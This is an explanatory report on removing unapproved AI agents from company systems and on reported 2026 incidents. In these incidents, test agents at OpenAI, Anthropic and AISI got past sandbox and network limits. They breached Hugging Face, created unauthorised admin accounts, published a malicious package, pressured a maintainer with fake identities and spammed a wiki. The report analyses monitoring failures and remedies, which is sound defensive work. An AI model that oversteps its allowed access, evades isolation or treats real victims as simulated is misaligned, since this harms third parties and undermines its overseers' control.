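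Companies also have to choose between blocking unapproved agents and informing the people who run them. Microsoft lets administrators block common ways of running OpenClaw. Agent Detector shows the employee a notice that they must acknowledge, and repeats it for as long as the agent remains, but never blocks anything. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking drives people to personal devices and web pages that the company can't see, and that most employees would comply if they knew the policy. This seems right for well-meaning employees, although nobody has yet measured whether the notices change what people do. A notice doesn't suit an agent that an intruder installed, because it would go to someone who never chose to run the agent and might not know how to remove it.

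### Removing an agent

Ending an agent's process stops only the current run. A schedule, a parent agent or a program that holds the task's token can start another. A cloud task has no process on the employee's laptop to end. The agent's credentials also stay valid, so a second copy could keep using them from another machine.

A security team therefore has to remove everything that would let the agent work again, in an order that doesn't destroy evidence or cause new damage:

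1. Preserve evidence. Copy the agent's configuration, saved prompts, logs and run history, and list its credentials, triggers and sub-agents.
2. Stop running work. Pause whatever starts the agent, then end its current runs, including sub-agents and background sessions.
3. Revoke its credentials at the services that issued them, and give replacements to any legitimate programs that shared them.
4. Remove schedules, other triggers, saved instructions, tool connections and leftover software.
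5. Check whether the agent returns.

The team should collect evidence first, because cleaning up can change it. For example, archiving the session of a successful Claude Code cloud run changes the run's listed outcome to cancelled. At this stage, pausing a task is safer than deleting it because a paused task keeps its configuration. But if the agent is deleting files or sending data out, the team should stop it immediately and then collect whatever evidence remains.

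Stopping an agent's work before revoking its credentials avoids a problem like the one at PocketOS, where an agent hit a credential mismatch and looked for another token. An agent that loses access in the middle of a task might do the same. If a thief may have copied the credentials, revocation should come first, because stopping the agent won't keep the thief from using them.

Revocation often takes longer than the other steps because an agent may hold several kinds of access. A Claude Code cloud task can have a token that starts it, connectors to outside services, a GitHub connection and keys stored in its environment. Deleting the starting token takes effect at once but leaves the other access in place. An unregistered agent has no inventory entry listing its credentials, so the team has to identify them from its saved evidence.

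The Cline case shows why the fourth step has to cover more than the program that caused the problem. The maintainers' corrected release no longer installed OpenClaw, but OpenClaw was a separate program, so updating Cline would not have removed an existing copy. Each affected developer also had to uninstall OpenClaw, and anyone who had run it would need to check which accounts and files it could access.

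The final check has to last longer than the longest gap between the agent's runs. A week without activity doesn't show that a monthly job is gone, and a task that starts when someone opens a pull request may not run again until the next one. The team should repeat the search that found the agent and watch for attempts to use the revoked credentials. A refused sign-in with an old token means a copy of the agent, or someone else with the token, is still active.

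## What the 2026 laboratory incidents showed about access limits

In July 2026, OpenAI had to remove accounts and programs that its agents had created without approval on the systems where it trains and tests models. The agents had started in authorised tests and had also broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. That summer, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed tests in which agents had acted against real organisations or people.

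### What OpenAI's agents could reach

OpenAI runs each training or test session in its own container, where the agent gets a command line, Python and sometimes a browser or a way to install packages. The agents in this incident had no direct internet access and installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted inside its research network. Artifactory could download from public registries, which made it an indirect path to the internet. Many research workloads shared the same Artifactory credential by design, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

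Between May and July, agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They could send the first messages without exploiting a software flaw because the shared credential OpenAI had issued for installing packages also allowed other actions. OpenAI meant agents to work in isolation from one another in most of its training and testing, but a shared service that stores what its users leave there connects them.

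### From the first alert to the last shutdown

The main activity came from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message channel, and internet access that OpenAI had not allowed | Did not escalate it to the leaders who later handled the July 5 response |
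| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym agents, but let the run continue |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found an unauthorised persistent account and signs of administrator-level control | Took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | | Resumed cyber evaluations |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion | Asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
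| July 19 | A new alert flagged unusual use of identities linked to Artifactory | Opened an investigation and began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Informed Hugging Face and began containment |
| July 29 | Staff found another running version from the same model family | Shut it down |

The June 27 alert worked, and responders found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call still advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents were supposed to attack software in this test, so signs of an attack may have looked like normal work.

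On July 5, responders treated the problem as a break-in at one service. They blocked the known weakness, removed the shared credential from new workloads, restricted the requests agents could make and rebuilt Artifactory. But agents could still reach the rebuilt service, which could still reach the internet. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had internet access again. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13, and OpenAI's next alert came six days later.

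OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response did not know how significant the messages were, although its on-call staff had identified the message channel eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

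OpenAI linked the July 19 alert to Hugging Face because responders had preserved files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and those files contained Hugging Face credentials. Nothing in the alert itself indicated a link. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory in its own investigation.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages and ended six groups of containers that models had started. Later that day, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs, cut off outgoing connections from its research containers and removed Artifactory from that environment. It also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, which is safer than cleaning it because a rebuild does not depend on finding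 every change the agents made.

If anyone had regularly compared Artifactory's administrators with a list of approved ones, they should have found those 22 accounts before the July 19 alert. OpenAI also seems to have lacked a complete record of where its models were running. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the model family behind the incident, but six days later they found a version that had carried little traffic. A search that relies on activity is most likely to miss such a version.

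The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the decision on June 27, the response on July 5 and the detection on July 19, so what OpenAI noticed, and when, is known mainly from its own account. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the investigators also had only a few days at OpenAI's offices.

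### Which assumption each remedy replaces

| Assumption that failed | OpenAI's remedy |
|---|---|
| An agent without direct internet access cannot get online | Two independent network layers, one at the sandbox and one across the cluster |
| A container separates an agent's code well enough from the machine under it | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code |
| A package service only supplies packages | Removal of Artifactory from the research environment; isolation, restriction or replacement of other shared services |
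| Many agents can safely share a credential | Removal of the shared credential from new workloads |
| Staff can quickly find and stop all the affected work | Tools to halt work by workload type, agent type or task |
| Staff who see an alert will know when to stop a run | Fixed triggers for escalation, and a pause by default after a severe alert |

OpenAI made some of these changes in July, but the tools for halting work were still in development in August. They would have helped most between July 20 and 29, when responders had to find everywhere the models were running.

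The default pause would have mattered most on June 27. Under the new rule, responders who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The staff on call that day had established that the activity was real. Whether the rule would have stopped the run depends on how severe a rating OpenAI's new system would have given the alert.

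OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning. That monitoring did not cover these evaluations, but OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Staff had already received an alert two weeks before the breach, so the page would have helped only if they had acted on it.

### Automatic review, tested afterwards

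Codex's Auto-review was not running during the evaluations. OpenAI later applied it to records of some of the runs. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

A replay can't show what the agents would have done after a refusal. These agents rarely gave up, so they might have tried other actions until the reviewer missed one. Repeated refusals might also have ended some runs early.

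Dangerous actions are also easy to flag in a test that consists of attacks. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged even the assigned ExploitGym work as unsafe. To be useful during such a test, a reviewer has to allow attacks on the assigned target and stop attacks on anyone else's system. OpenAI's replay does not show that Auto-review can tell the two apart.

In another experiment after the incident, OpenAI compared agents given Codex's usual framework and instructions with agents given the sparse instructions it uses for research. The first group's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than a hundredth of the second group's. Codex's usual setup can therefore make agents overstep much less often, but it does not reduce what they can reach when they do.

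### Anthropic's tests with an unnoticed connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. The search, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents in environments supplied by an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Agents got into the systems of three real organisations, and one published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later.

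The first of these incidents dated from April, but nobody had noticed them, including the two affected organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records from many kinds of training and testing and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised that view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), after finding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment. Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made the harm possible and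 a more careful model would have stopped.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access except a connection to the model. The credentials for that connection stay outside the sandbox. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the agent leaves the permitted scope.

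Testers should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model has a reason to treat a real company's computer as part of an exercise. Codex's prompt does describe its sandbox to the model, which is harmless as long as the description is true.

Anthropic retrospectively tested safeguards on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The cyberattack filters in Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three, and the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards missed the malicious package incident because the agent's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's plan also relies on monitors that read reasoning, so it may have the same weakness. Auto mode's reviewer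 does not see the agent's explanations, which protects it from being misled in this way.

### AISI's test with internet access

AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would, and it had switched off the model developers' filters against cyberattacks. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. The staff running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that the agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

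AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of 122 runs, between July 25 and 28. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions but says that only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

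The sandbox was not breached, and no agent tried to break out of it. But it protected only AISI's own systems, and the agents could still reach other people's systems over the internet. The agents needed network access to download tools, which requires much less access than the open internet. AISI had accepted the risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. One agent also left accounts and instructions on a public site, where agents in later runs found and used them, so ending the first run had not removed everything that agent created.

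AISI already used finer network controls in its other evaluations. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. The alert had come from general network monitoring, so AISI also decided to build monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run. AISI said on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was able to resume most of the work it had paused.

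### Web-reading agents that posted to a wiki

Other OpenAI agents were doing timed research tasks in an environment meant to let them read the internet but not write to it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). From May, they posted answers and advice on cheating to DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits that agents made over roughly two months. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, but the agents kept posting.

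If a site accepts edits from anyone, agents need no credentials that an operator could restrict. Only a control on the agents' side could have limited them to reading. Giving them cached pages would have worked, because they can't edit the site through a stored copy.

The public learned of the posts on September 4, when Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI then confirmed the incident but did not say when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which suggests that staff had found the activity and ended it. Nolan reports that no American law required OpenAI to disclose the case. The European Commission had received a report about it but would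 not say when.

Within hours of the Reuters story, an independent researcher was sharing more sites where the agents had posted, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Reuters later put the number at ten or more. The agents had not hidden well, as about half of the wiki accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI said its wider review had so far found nothing as severe or as large as the Hugging Face incident.

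### What each operator knew

| Case | Access the operator intended | Access the agents had | How the activity came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Package installation | The internet, through the package service | Internal alerts on June 27 and July 19; Hugging Face's own disclosure |
| Anthropic | None | The open internet | A search of old records, up to about seven months later |
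| AISI | The open internet | The open internet | Network monitoring, about three days after the first such action |
| Public wiki | Reading the web | Reading and posting | Outside researchers, about four months after the first posts |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the laboratory tests had failed in different ways but shared one fault: "they weren't being monitored". His description fits Anthropic, which generally reviewed only a sample of its test records afterwards. It fits AISI in part, because AISI's general monitoring caught the agents even though nobody was watching the test itself. It fits OpenAI least well, because although OpenAI did not monitor the models' reasoning in these tests, its network monitoring raised an alert on June 27 and its staff understood much of what they saw.

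### Tests without safeguards and ordinary use

The conditions in these tests made overstepping more likely than it would be in an office. The agents in the cybersecurity tests had instructions to carry out attacks and ran without the filters that released products have. OpenAI's agents also had far larger reasoning budgets than some of its customers' agents get, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The 9 runs out of 43 therefore can't be used to estimate how often Mythos 5 would do such things in a normal job.

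The same faults in access controls can occur outside laboratories. The PocketOS deletion, for example, happened during routine commercial work. A company's package mirror can have outside access, and its agents can share a key, whatever safeguards the model has. An intruder or a prompt injection could exploit these gaps.

It is harder to say what the tests reveal about the models themselves, because Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's test in simulation to examine whether this was a reason to discount the model's behaviour. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI found similar results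 in models from other developers, and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation.

In Anthropic's recreation of the malicious package incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to real systems, and considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

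Some agents outside the laboratories also run without these filters. Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without its safeguards against cyberattacks, and in August it was preparing rules for these partners similar to those it had set for outside testers.
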